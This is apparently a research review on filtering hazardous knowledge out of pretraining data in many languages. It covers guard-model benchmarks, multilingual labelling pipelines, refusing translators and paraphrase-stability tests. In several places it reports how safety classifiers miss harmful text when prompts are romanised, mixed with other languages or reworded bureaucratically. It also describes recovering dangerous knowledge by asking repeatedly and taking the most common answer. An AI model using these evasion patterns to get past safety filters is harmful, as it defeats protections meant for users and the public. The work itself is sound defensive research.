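| MD Judge | 85 | 39 | 91 | 38 |
| DuoGuard | 92 | 50 | 89 | 42 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 84 | 83 | 91 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| PolyGuard | 91 | 83 | 94 | 86 |

MD Judge and Aegis-Defensive were both trained mainly on English data and score about the same in English. In other languages, MD Judge loses more than half its F1, while Aegis-Defensive loses little. A classifier trained on English labels can evidently work well in other languages, but its English score doesn't show whether it will.

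Performance in a single language can be much worse than these averages. Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on separate collections of toxic text, where DuoGuard caught 94% of the English examples and 0.7% of the Ukrainian ones. MD Judge caught 68% and 6%. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different texts, but the choice of examples can hardly explain a recall below 1%.

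Models usually do better in languages with more available text. In the African-language tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, with policies written in the same language as the dialogues, models misjudged 24% of Swahili dialogues and 32% of Zulu ones, but 42% of Luganda and 44% of Nyanja ones.

The language of the policy mattered too. The 120-billion-parameter guard model's F1 fell from 95 to 52 in that setting, but only to 81 when the dialogues were in African languages and the policies stayed in English. Much of the drop therefore came from the translated policies, some of which may have contained translation errors. A developer using a large model to judge Polish documents should try English instructions first.

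Some guard models perform almost equally well across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that a model trained on English and ten Indian languages had an F1 only about 0.01 higher in English than in the Indian languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model that did nearly as well on low-resource languages it hadn't trained on as on those it had. The *CREST* result is the best evidence here that a developer may not need labels in every language, though it concerns guard models and doesn't cover long technical documents.

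However, a small gap between languages doesn't guarantee high recall. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, generated test prompts directly in 13 language settings, including English, instead of translating them. PolyGuard caught 67% of the plainly worded harmful prompts but only 21% of those rewritten as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The prompts broke rules taken from regional AI regulations, which may not match PolyGuard's definition of harm, but that mismatch doesn't explain why rewording had such a large effect. Professional wording is also closer to the language of the papers and manuals that a hazard filter screens.

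### Romanised, mixed and machine-translated text

Many people write their language in Latin letters even though it has its own script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,049 Bangla prompts in three versions, one in Bangla script, one in Latin letters and one with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table shows the share of harmful or offensive prompts that each model judged safe.

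| Model | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 33% | 35% | 60% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 32% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 47% | 49% |

Some of the misses may come from different definitions of harm, because nearly a quarter of these prompts were offensive without asking for harmful help. But every column contains the same prompts, so definitions can't explain why PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many when they were written in Latin letters. IndicGuard's near-equal scores across languages did not reveal this weakness. Real romanised text may be even harder to classify, because people spell as they like, while a single model romanised all of these prompts.

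Kabir and colleagues also trained a small encoder on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of the prompts in any of them. That result probably overstates how well the encoder works. More than 80% of the safe test prompts were product reviews that the team had turned into customer-service requests with templates, so the encoder could have learned to recognise the templates. Still, the result suggests that a student model can learn romanised spelling if the labels include it.

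Mixing languages often hurts a classifier's performance less than translating the whole text, presumably because some English words remain. On one set of prompts, Kumar and colleagues found that MD Judge's F1 was 83 in English, 74 when the prompts mixed languages and 43 after full translation. An English student model can still miss a hazard on a mixed web page if the English words are all in the introduction and the instructions are in Polish. Scoring such a page in chunks would at least stop the harmless English text from dominating the score.

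A website may use machine translation to publish the same article in ten languages. A filter that removes the English original can leave the nine translations in the corpus, and near-duplicate searches such as MinHash won't match them to the original. When the filter removes an English page, the developer could look for links to its translations and check those too.

A classifier that does well on text by native speakers may do worse on machine translations. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on machine-translated examples and another only on real conversations in many languages. On a benchmark of translated prompts and replies, the version trained on translations had an F1 of 85, compared with 65 for the other. On collections of toxic text, the version trained on real conversations had slightly higher recall, 82% against 80%. The two training sets also covered different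 kinds of harm, so translation explains only part of these differences.

### Why missed foreign text matters for an English model

These gaps matter even to a developer who expects only English-speaking users, because a user can question the model in Polish and a corpus described as English usually contains some Polish. In 2022, Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated that six English corpora then in common use each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Other languages made up 0.78% of the training text for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, both English models.

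Missing hazardous documents in other languages matters more when the filter works well in English. Suppose that 0.78% of all hazardous documents are in other languages and the filter catches none of them. If it catches 90% of the hazardous English documents, the non-English documents make up about 7% of everything it misses. If it catches 99%, they make up about 44%. For an English corpus, it makes sense to improve English recall first and deal with other languages once that recall is very high. In a deliberately multilingual corpus, other languages can account for most of the misses even before English recall improves.

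Knowledge from a foreign document is also partly available in English, though researchers disagree about how much transfers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studies an English model further trained on Persian text. The researchers removed every Persian mention of certain people and things from that text, then asked the model about them in Persian, so correct answers had to draw on what it had learned in English. The transfer score was 39.9%, and they concluded that most of the English knowledge was not accessible in Persian. The experiment didn't test transfer from Persian to English, the direction that matters to developers of hazard filters.

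Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) give more reason for concern in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. One question was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, which a Hindi article gives as 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi. In other languages, its answers varied between attempts but were scattered around the right year.

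Piratla and colleagues estimate that for 90% to 95% of the questions, the model has the knowledge but recalls it unreliably in the second language. Combining several answers to the same question improved transfer by up to 12 points. A user could recover dangerous knowledge the same way, by asking ten times and taking the most common answer.

The two results may differ because one came from an English model with Persian added later, and the other from much larger commercial systems that support many languages. The questions in both studies were mostly about short facts, whereas a laboratory technique involves many connected steps. If a model recalls each step unreliably in English, the whole procedure could be useless, even if the model could describe it in the original language.

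A developer could measure this leakage directly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a set of 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, which researchers can add to training text in a chosen language any number of times. To test a hazard filter, the developer could invent a harmless laboratory procedure, add it to the corpus only in Polish, train a small model and ask about the procedure in both Polish and English. Repeating this with different numbers of copies would show how many Polish documents the filter can miss before a user can get the procedure from the model in English.

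## Labelling in many languages

To get labels in languages other than English, a developer can have a teacher label the original documents or have an English classifier score translations of them. The labels can then train one student for all languages or a separate student for each. Published filters cover all four options, but three identify good text and the fourth identifies toxic text. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on hazardous knowledge.

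All four filters use a multilingual encoder with frozen weights and train only a small head on the labels. Several heads can share one encoder, so a developer who already runs an encoder for quality filtering could add a hazard head and score every page with little extra compute. The developer would then not need an English blocklist like the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

### A teacher that reads the original documents

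*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes JQL, a set of filters that score web pages in 35 European languages for educational value. The teacher models were given each page in its original language, but their instructions and answers were in English. The idea was that a language model can often understand a language it can't write well.

To choose the teachers, the team compared models' scores with human ones. Fifteen people rated 511 English web pages from 0 to 5 using FineWeb's scoring rules, with three people rating each page. The team then machine-translated the pages into the other languages and gave each translation its original's human score. They picked three open models that agreed well with the human scores: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did much worse and often gave answers that weren't on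 the scale.

The three teachers labelled up to 500,000 pages per language, more than 14 million in all, which took about 24,500 H100 GPU-hours. The students needed far fewer pages, as their performance levelled off at about 500,000 in total across all 35 languages. It was noticeably worse with fewer than 50,000. At the same speed, Mistral alone could label 500,000 pages in about 160 GPU-hours.

Ali and colleagues chose Snowflake Arctic Embed 2.0 as the encoder, which places texts with the same meaning close together whatever their language. They trained only the head, which has about a million parameters, less than 1% of the total. Training the encoder as well gave worse results and took hours per pass over the data instead of a minute. RoBERTa gained a lot from full training in Blevins and Zettlemoyer's tests, but it had been pretrained on very little text in most of the languages tested,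 so it had more to learn.

The team measured performance with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The best student, trained on Mistral's labels, had an average correlation of 0.744 with the human scores across the 35 languages. On average, the students did slightly better than their teachers. Part of the reason is that students output decimals, which allow a finer ranking than the teachers' whole numbers, so their higher correlation doesn't show that they corrected wrong labels.

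Students also worked in languages for which they had no labels. They tended to do slightly better after training on related languages than after training only on other language families. Without further training, JQL's students did about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese as in the European languages, and their results in Thai were above the European average.

Correlations were notably lower for Irish, Maltese and Basque. The teachers had scored at least 327,000 pages in each of these languages, so a shortage of labels can't be the cause. Ali and colleagues suspect that the encoder had been trained on too little text in them. Giving it 8,192 tokens of each page instead of 512 raised the correlation by about 7 points on average, and by up to 12 points in low-resource languages such as Irish and Maltese. In such languages, 512 tokens probably cover less of the page.

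All these correlations come from translations of the same 511 English pages, so they don't cover anything that people write about only in Irish or Thai.

### An English classifier that scores translations

A developer with a good English classifier can use it to label text in other languages by translating the text first. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 0.1% of the web pages in each of 100 languages, about 5 million pages in total. They translated these into English with the language model Qwen3-32B, which took about 750 H100 hours. Two existing English quality classifiers, one of them FineWeb's, scored the translations. The researchers then trained a new student model to predict those scores from the original pages, and added about a million English pages to the training data.

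The student never takes a translation as input, so the developer doesn't have to translate the rest of the corpus. Sabolčec and colleagues could instead have translated scored English pages into the other languages, which would have needed no new scores. They decided against it because they wanted the training pages to reflect what people write in each language, and because the translation models they tried were better at translating into English.

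The team tested each student by using it to pick the top 10% of pages in every language, training a 1-billion-parameter language model on those pages and averaging the model's scores on nine benchmarks. The table shows the results for students that learned from FineWeb's scores.

| Languages in the student's training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No quality filter | 38.5% |
| English only | 40.8% |
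| English and 5 others | 41.2% |
| English and 10 others | 40.8% |
| English and 20 others | 41.4% |
| English and 40 others | 41.2% |
| English and 100 others | 41.4% |

The student trained only on English achieved almost four fifths of the full gain across the nine benchmarks. It achieved about the same share on the six multilingual ones, so the benchmarks in English don't explain the result.

A likelier explanation is the encoder's earlier training on text in over 1,800 languages. The encoder probably represents a good Danish page much like a good English one, so a head that separates good pages from bad in English also does so in Danish. Picking the top 10% within each language also hides any tendency to give all Danish pages low scores.

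Sabolčec and colleagues compared how student models scored ordinary web pages and how they scored encyclopedia articles that a language model had written. The students ranked the articles higher even in languages missing from their training data, including Basque. But scores were lower in those languages than in familiar ones, so a hazard filter would need separate thresholds for them. Adding training languages improved the results.

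For languages beyond the 100, the team compared the student's scores with those of three large models. All the correlations were positive except one in each of two very small languages. This is fairly weak evidence, since the large models may not understand such languages well either.

English labels fell short on local knowledge. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.3% when the student had trained only on English and 61.6% when it had trained on all the languages. The English-trained student may have undervalued pages on subjects that English pages rarely cover. A hazard filter trained only on English might similarly miss a technique that people describe mainly in Russian or Chinese.

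A model trained to imitate another can also pick up its errors. FineWeb's classifier is trained to imitate Llama, and the new student is trained to imitate FineWeb's classifier on translated text. An English hazard student that learned mostly from papers would underrate the hazard in a forum post translated from Polish, and the multilingual student would learn to underrate it in the original. A developer can avoid one step by having the large teacher judge the translations.

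This method and JQL's need similar amounts of compute. Translation took about 0.15 GPU-hours per thousand pages. Judging a thousand originals three times each with Mistral took about 0.3 GPU-hours, so judging them once would take around 0.1. The pages differed in length, but translating a page clearly doesn't take much less compute than having a teacher judge the original.

### One student for all languages

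In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns more from many languages than from one. They took examples of good text from collections such as Wikipedia-based questions and chat conversations, and examples of ordinary text from random web pages, without using a teacher. They used up to 100,000 good examples per language and repeated the examples for small languages at most three times.

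A pooled student was compared with single-language students by training language models on the pages each one selected. The pooled student also had a larger set of good examples to learn from. The table therefore includes single-language students trained on the larger set, and students trained on a different random sample of the smaller set. All scores are average benchmark accuracies.

| Language | No filter | Single language | Single language, different sample | Single language, larger set | Pooled, larger set |
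|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
| Arabic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 37.0% | 37.6% |

Drawing a different sample of examples changed the results by 0.1 to 0.8 points, and none of the differences between pooled and single-language students is clearly larger than that. In Spanish, the pooled student scores about a point higher than the basic single-language one. When both students use the larger set, the gain from pooling is about half a point in Spanish and Arabic and almost nothing in Chinese, and French gets slightly worse.

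The French result improved to 42.1% when the pooled student kept 15% of pages instead of 10%. Turki and colleagues present this as a benefit of pooling, but they didn't test a single-language student at 15%, so the gain may come entirely from keeping more pages.

The better reason to pool languages is that each one then needs fewer labels. JQL's final students had about 14,000 training pages per language, and Ali and colleagues found that pooled students did only slightly worse than single-language ones. A pooled student can also score languages that have no labels. I expect pooling to beat single-language training mainly where a language has few labels and the encoder represents it well. Turki and colleagues didn't test such a language, since their encoder, XLM-R, was trained on plenty of text in all four of theirs.

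Training a student on languages related to the target language may not help much. In Turki and colleagues' experiment, a language model scored 41.5% when a student trained only on Nordic languages selected its French pages, and 40.6% when the student was trained on Romance languages other than French. They suggest that the Romance student learned grammatical patterns from Spanish and Italian that don't quite fit French. Given the noise, the two students may be equally good. Related languages helped slightly in JQL, but overall the evidence doesn't favour choosing training languages by family.

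The Nordic student may also have relied on formatting, a simpler signal than quality. Turki and colleagues point out that their good examples shared formatting, such as Wikipedia's layout and chat templates, which looks the same in Swedish and French. Relying on formatting does little harm in a quality filter, because well-formatted pages are often good. But a student trained to detect hazards using hazardous papers and random web pages could learn to detect reference lists in any language. It would then remove harmless Polish papers and keep hazardous Polish forum posts.

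One remedy is to train on harder negative examples. In a second round of training, Turki and colleagues replaced the random pages with ones that an earlier student had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were mostly fluent but uninformative. This raised the pooled student's result in French and Spanish but lowered it in Chinese and Arabic. For a student that detects hazardous text, the equivalent would be ordinary virology documents in Polish, each labelled by a teacher to keep real hazards out of the harmless examples.

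### A separate head for each language

The toxicity filter in *Apertus* has separate heads for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the labels came from a collection of texts rated for violence and for four kinds of bias, such as racial or religious bias. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five scales. They then discarded harmless examples until each language had equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones.

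Separate heads let a developer adapt the definition of harm to each language, but the definitions can also come to differ by accident. The Chinese head was trained on an extra set of comments labelled for sexual toxicity. If it removes different kinds of text from those the Polish head removes, the cause may be the labels rather than the language. Such a difference in definitions is the concept shift described in the first section, and it makes recall hard to compare between languages.

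The team chose the final version of each head by its accuracy on a test set that was half toxic and half harmless. That accuracy is a poor guide to how well the head picks the 5% of documents that the filter removes in each language, which requires separating the worst documents from merely unpleasant ones.

The toxicity filter didn't check code, mathematics or the collections chosen for educational value, because the team considered these already filtered. That rule is reasonable for insults but would be a mistake in a hazard filter. A collection chosen for educational value may well contain more technical biology than the average web page, so a hazard filter should check it first.

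Separate heads also need enough positive examples in every language. For hazardous knowledge, these would be difficult to collect even in these nine languages. A developer may struggle to find a few hundred hazardous documents in Dutch, for example.

### Finding rare documents

A student that works well as a quality filter can be a poor hazard filter, even if it ranks hazards as accurately as it ranks quality. Suppose the true scores and the student's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.74, close to JQL's best result. If a quality filter keeps the 10% of pages the student scores highest, about half of them are truly in the top 10%, and many of the others only just miss. If the hazardous documents are the true top 0.05%, removing the 0.5% the student scores highest would catch only about 53% of them. To catch 90%, the filter would have to remove about 4% of the corpus,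 or nearly 90 documents for each hazardous one it catches.

Real hazards may stand out more than a bell curve implies, so a student model trained to detect them could do better than this. JQL's test can't show whether it would, because only 11 of its 511 pages came from the highest score level.

Random sampling also supplies too few hazardous training examples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, JQL's 14,000 pages per language would contain about seven hazardous pages. The 5 million pages that Sabolčec and colleagues translated would contain about 2,500, most of them in the largest languages because the sample included more pages from larger languages.

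A developer therefore has to search for hazardous documents before labelling. The developer can train a first student on English labels with a multilingual encoder, run it on the Polish slice and have the teacher label the highest-scoring documents. Suppose a million Polish documents include 500 hazardous ones, and the top 10,000 by score include 300 of those. A random sample of 10,000 would include only about five. Labelling the top 10,000 would take Mistral about three GPU-hours at JQL's speed. It would also provide good negative examples, because many of the documents would be harmless ones on neighbouring subjects.

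Keyword searches in the local language can find documents that the first student ranks low. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) made 8.6 trillion tokens of the Apertus training data searchable, partly to look for chemical-weapon agents and their ingredients in several languages. Their tool also supports fuzzy searches, which tolerate spelling differences. Some of their 17 search terms are common chemicals, so a match only marks a document for the teacher to read.

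Translating hazardous English text can add examples in languages where searches find almost none. *CREST* describes a guard model trained on English data translated into many languages, and acknowledges that translation may lose cultural and contextual cues. The developer should keep all translations of a document in the same split as the original, for the same reason that rewrites of a paper are kept together. Training data can also contain translations that nobody added deliberately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a check for benchmark questions in a multilingual set of training conversations, where about 71% of 9,114 flagged items were real translations of benchmark questions.

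### Translators that refuse or soften text

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes toxicity filters that translate a text and then apply an English classifier. Many language models refuse to translate harmful text, and the paper reports that refusals by safety-trained translation models could severely limit how much toxic text reached the classifier. Fine-tuning the model on translation reduced the refusals.

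Even rare refusals can ruin the labels if they are concentrated in hazardous text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports tests of two older models on a standard translation test set. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. All the refused sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. One sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. If 0.05% of the documents in a corpus were hazardous, a model that refused half of them and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of only 0.025%.

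Conventional translation services are less likely to refuse, which is why *CultureGuard* uses Google Translate. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes using a guard model to mark unsafe English samples, about 5% of the total, and a conventional service to translate those. This works less well on a Polish corpus, because the guard model would first have to recognise the hazards in Polish. It is simpler to send every refused document to a conventional service and have the teacher judge the translation. A refusal is also a useful hint that the document may be hazardous.

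Softened translations are harder to notice because they look complete. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports that most standard translation models either toned down toxic comments or mistranslated local slang when translating from Singlish, Singapore's everyday English, into other languages. Including example translations with similar slang in the prompt helped. The researchers checked the results by translating them back into Singlish.

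Checking a translation by translating it back into the original language can miss technical terms that the translation blurred. Polish bakers distinguish "zakwas", a sourdough starter, from "zaczyn", the leaven they build from it for a particular loaf. A translator might call both "starter", making two steps of the recipe look like one. If it then guesses the right Polish words from context when translating back, the check won't reveal the error. I found no measurement of how often this happens in hazardous documents. A script can catch some lost detail by comparing the numbers and units in the original with those in the translation.

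Translation also tends to work worst for the languages with the fewest labels. In *Translate, then Detect*, translating had a larger advantage over using a multilingual classifier directly when the language had more resources. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that safety methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages.

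### Choosing a method

The developer should test the encoder before paying for any labels. The test uses a few hundred reliably labelled English documents, half of them hazardous and half harmless but on neighbouring subjects. A service that doesn't refuse hazardous text translates them into each language, and a student trained on other English documents scores the translations. If the AUC is close to the English one, the encoder can probably handle the language. If it is near 0.5, as might happen in Maltese or Javanese, and the translations are sound, more labels are unlikely to help and the developer needs a different encoder.

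To test the teacher next, experts who know the language label a few hundred original documents, some with high scores and some with low scores. The teacher labels the same documents twice, once in the original language and once in translation, with English instructions both times. The developer then uses whichever version gives labels that agree better with the experts' labels, looking mainly at how many of the hazardous documents the teacher identifies.

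| Result of the tests | Source of labels | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder and the teacher both handle the language | The teacher reads the originals | One pooled head |
| The encoder handles it, but the teacher does better on translations | The teacher reads translations | One pooled head, trained on the originals |
| The pooled head does poorly despite several hundred native hazards | The same labels | A separate head, if it does better on native test documents |
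| No available encoder handles the language | None needed for training | A large model scores the slice directly |
| There is no money for new labels | English labels and translated English hazards | One pooled head, with a threshold for each language |

A single head trained on pooled labels from all the languages is the sensible default, since it did about as well as separate heads in the quality experiments and needs fewer hazardous examples per language. Before replacing it with a separate head for a language, the developer should train both several times on different samples of the labels, because a difference of a point or less could easily be chance, as it was in the experiments by Turki and colleagues.

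Having a large model score a whole slice is realistic only for small languages such as Maltese, not for the whole web. At JQL's speed, Mistral would need about 320 GPU-hours to judge a million documents three times each, or about a third of that to judge each once.

For most languages, experts will be harder to get than computing time. Labelling 20,000 documents in each of ten languages with Mistral takes about 64 GPU-hours at JQL's speed. At five minutes per document, an expert needs 25 hours to read 300 documents in one language, so ten languages require 250 expert hours. A developer who can hire experts in only three languages should choose those with the most expected hazards in the coverage table and use translated tests for the rest.

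## Testing and training for stable scores on reworded text

Nobody seems to have measured how often rewording changes a hazard filter's decision. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran the closest test in *Guarding the Meaning*. They measured label flips in six guard models, then trained the models to give steadier scores. The training helped, though less than the headline figure suggests. For a hazard filter, labelled rewrites of both hazardous and harmless documents seem a better starting point.

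### Where reworded text comes from

A technique that first appears in a paper may turn up again in a review article, a textbook chapter, a news story and a student's notes. Developers now add many more versions by having language models rephrase web pages, partly because strict quality filters leave too little text for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built the Nemotron-CC corpus, note that the filters behind two popular English datasets discarded about 90% of the data. Their own corpus includes two trillion rephrased tokens, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

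Niklaus and colleagues had a small model rewrite FineWeb pages as tutorials, question-and-answer lists, tables and maths problems. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours and produced 1.35 billion documents with 486 billion tokens. They didn't filter for or against any topic, so a hazardous page in FineWeb could have reached the new dataset in another form. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that good training mixes settled at about 30% rephrased text.

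Model-written versions tend to be shorter than the originals. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes encyclopedia-style rewrites that averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the source pages. Model-written text can also repeat stock phrases. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths problems from one model and found that 115 began with identical text. A student classifier could learn to use such an opening as a shortcut.

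### Filtering before or after rephrasing

Filtering before rephrasing avoids the work of rewriting hazardous pages and keeps one hazardous page from becoming several. Filtering afterwards gives the student another chance to detect a hazard. It can also catch rewrites that are more dangerous than their source, as could happen when a model turns a loose description into a step-by-step tutorial.

Suppose a corpus has 100 hazardous documents, a model writes four equally hazardous rephrasings of each, and the filter catches 90% of all versions. If its misses are independent, the order of filtering and rephrasing has these effects.

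| When the filter runs | Hazardous versions left, out of 500 | Originals with at least one version left |
|---|---|---|
| Before rephrasing only | 50 | 10 |
| After rephrasing only, on each version separately | 50 | 41 |
| On originals first, then on the rephrasings | 14 | 10 |
| After rephrasing, removing all five versions if it flags one | almost none | almost none |

Real misses won't be independent, because the versions share a subject. If the filter missed either all versions of a document or none, every row would show 50 versions from 10 originals. The last rule also removes more harmless text. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per version, it could remove up to 2.5% of harmless documents along with all their rephrasings.

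If the pipeline records the source of each rephrasing, a reasonable compromise is to filter the originals, score the rephrasings too, and have a larger model check an original and all its rephrasings whenever the student classifier flags any of them.

Published pipelines leave gaps in hazard filtering for reworded text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* describes filters for use after rephrasing that remove text that is repetitive or in the wrong language, which catches failed rewrites but not hazards. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes rewriting pages that quality filters had discarded. If a hazard filter checks only the pages that pass the quality filter, a discarded hazardous page never gets a hazard score and can re-enter the training data as a polished rewrite.

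*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that scores pages for safety and then rewrites harmful ones to explain their risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. A rewrite of a page containing hazardous knowledge would still teach the method if it added warnings but kept the method, so the developer should score the rewritten text too.

### Running a paraphrase test

The developer starts with documents that experts have labelled, perhaps 200 hazardous ones and 200 harmless ones on related subjects. A language model rewrites each document in several forms found in the corpus. The developer checks that each rewrite keeps the original's meaning and hazard level, then scores all the versions with the student.

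Here are invented results for the bread-baking student from the first section, with a threshold of 0.50.

| Version of one rye recipe | Still teaches the method? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | Yes | 0.81 | Caught |
| Textbook passage | Yes | 0.77 | Caught |
| Questions and answers | Yes | 0.64 | Caught |
| Grandmother's letter | Yes | 0.38 | Label flip |
| News story without quantities or times | No | 0.22 | Correct change |

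One of the three rewrites that keep the method changes the classifier's label. Pinneri and Louizos count a text as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so their measure rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the label, a text with five paraphrases has a 23% chance of being counted as flipped, and a text with fifteen has a 54% chance.

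A hazard filter's developer should report both the share of rewrites that flip the filter's decision and the share of documents with at least one flip. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports a similar pair of measures for question answering: the error rate on a single paraphrase and the worst case over five. The developer should also report flips in each direction. If ten hazardous documents drop below the threshold when reworded and ten others rise above it, the filter is unstable even though its recall hasn't changed.

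Score spread is the range or standard deviation of the scores within each set of versions. It can reveal instability that hasn't yet caused a flip. When the threshold is near zero, it works better on log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), than on raw scores s. At O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105, for example, scores of 0.020 and 0.005 lead to opposite verdicts. The raw scores differ by only 0.015, but their log-odds differ by 1.4.

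A verdict can change even when the wording doesn't. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that judge an AI agent's next action, and included a placebo that changed only the spaces in the user's request. One guard changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo. A student with fixed weights won't vary from run to run like that, but a different line break could still change its score, so the placebo is worth including.

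Rewording the request in English raised the flip rate by at most 1.4 percentage points above the placebo rate for all but two of these guards. That is reassuring for those guards but is weak evidence about hazard filters, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request and left the action being judged unchanged. The most accurate guard gave the same verdicts when they removed the request.

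### Checking that the hazard is still there

If a rewrite changes a text's meaning, the classifier's label can change for that reason rather than because of the new wording. Pinneri and Louizos used one 4-billion-parameter model both to write paraphrases and to check them. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were close enough in meaning. Its precision was probably higher on the paraphrases it wrote, because more of those would have kept the original meaning. If four in five did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%.

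Some doubtful pairs still got through. In one printed example, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised a guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence lets authorised people in, so the higher score may be correct.

A more careful check is feasible. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two judge models from different developers to check their English rewordings and their German, French and Turkish translations, and also had a person read all 580 texts.

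Summaries need a separate check of the hazard level because a faithful summary can leave out what made the original hazardous. A summary of the rye recipe might mention a sourdough loaf with a long, cold rise but give no quantities, temperatures or order of steps. Nobody could bake from it, so it should score lower than the recipe. If the student scores it as high, it is probably scoring the subject rather than what the text teaches.

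Rephrasing models often drop material in this way. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of German text into 73 billion with a prompt that encouraged compression. The lost text was probably repetitive or chatty, but a rewrite of a hazardous document could lose the method. Experts therefore need to label each rewrite on its own. The developer can then measure how often the classifier's decision flips on rewrites that keep the hazard, and check separately that scores fall on those that lose it.

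### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors, and then paraphrase its responses. Each guard scored the safety of every version from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. The table shows the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, grouped by the original's score.

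| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the unsafe band are more worrying, because a hazard filter that behaved the same way would let reworded hazards into the training data.

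However, the unsafe band seems to contain very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the counts, but the exact percentages fit small fractions such as 5 out of 14, 7 out of 18 and 17 out of 32, or multiples of them. If 5 out of 14 is right, the 95% Wilson interval for that flip rate is 16% to 61%. The safe band is far larger, since a flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 responses.

This imbalance also suggests that the high flip rates may partly reflect corrected errors. The bands come from the guards' own scores, not from human labels. When nearly all responses score as safe, some of the few unsafe scores are likely to be false alarms that depend on one particular wording, and a paraphrase would correct them. Developers of hazard filters can avoid this ambiguity by grouping documents by expert label.

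### Training versions of a text to agree

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The guard scores the paraphrases, a rule turns the scores p₁ to pₙ into one target p̂, and training reduces the average distance from that target:

L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n.

This consistency loss needs no human labels, but it also doesn't reward correct verdicts. A guard that gave every text a safety score of 1 would have zero loss and would never change its verdict when a text was reworded.

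Training the guards to match the mean score across paraphrases nearly eliminated flips among confidently safe responses, but it also raised safety scores overall and reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels. Some guards no longer rated anything confidently unsafe. This is probably because paraphrases of "unsafe" responses had often scored as safe before training, while the reverse was rare, so averaging mostly moved unsafe scores upwards. Using the median as the target also reduced accuracy.

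The skew-aware target that Pinneri and Louizos propose instead depends on which side the outliers are on. It converts the scores to log-odds and calculates Bowley's skewness from the quartiles:

(Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

The target is the 25th percentile if a few scores are much safer than the rest (positive skew), and the 75th if a few are much less safe (negative skew). For a roughly symmetric set, the target is slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th percentile.

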